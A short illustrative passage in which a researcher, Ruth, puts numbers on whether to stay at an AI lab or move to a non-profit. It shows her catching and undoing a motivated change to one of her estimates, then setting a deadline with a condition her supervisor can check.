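Ruth asks around again and learns that four of the last ten people who were promised access got it in time. She keeps her old values of 10 units with access and 2 without, so staying is now worth 2 + 8 × 0.4, or 5.2 units. Subtracting her earlier estimate of 0.5 to 2 units of harm leaves 3.2 to 4.7. The non-profit has a similar post open, which she still values at 6 units, or 5.5 after she subtracts 0.5 for the disruption of moving. That is more than staying is worth, so she would not accept the lab's offer today.

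In her first draft of the review, she had reached a different answer. She wrote that access "matters less than I thought" and raised the value of working without it from 2 units to 5. That made staying worth 7.0 before subtracting harm, well above 5.5. The supervisor notices the new number because the memo has the old one, and asks what she learned that changed it.

Roger also came to think that private access was overrated, and he gave a reason that other researchers could dispute. If Ruth had found a serious fault using a model that anyone can download, and the company had fixed it, she could reasonably raise the 2 and mark the change as made after joining. She has no such example, so she puts the 2 back.

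She then asks her manager for a written promise of access to the next model at least two weeks before its release, and gives the company until 30 November to reply. If it doesn't agree, she will apply for the non-profit post. This is an extension, like Roger's, but it has a condition the supervisor can check, and Ruth has agreed not to ask for a second extension.
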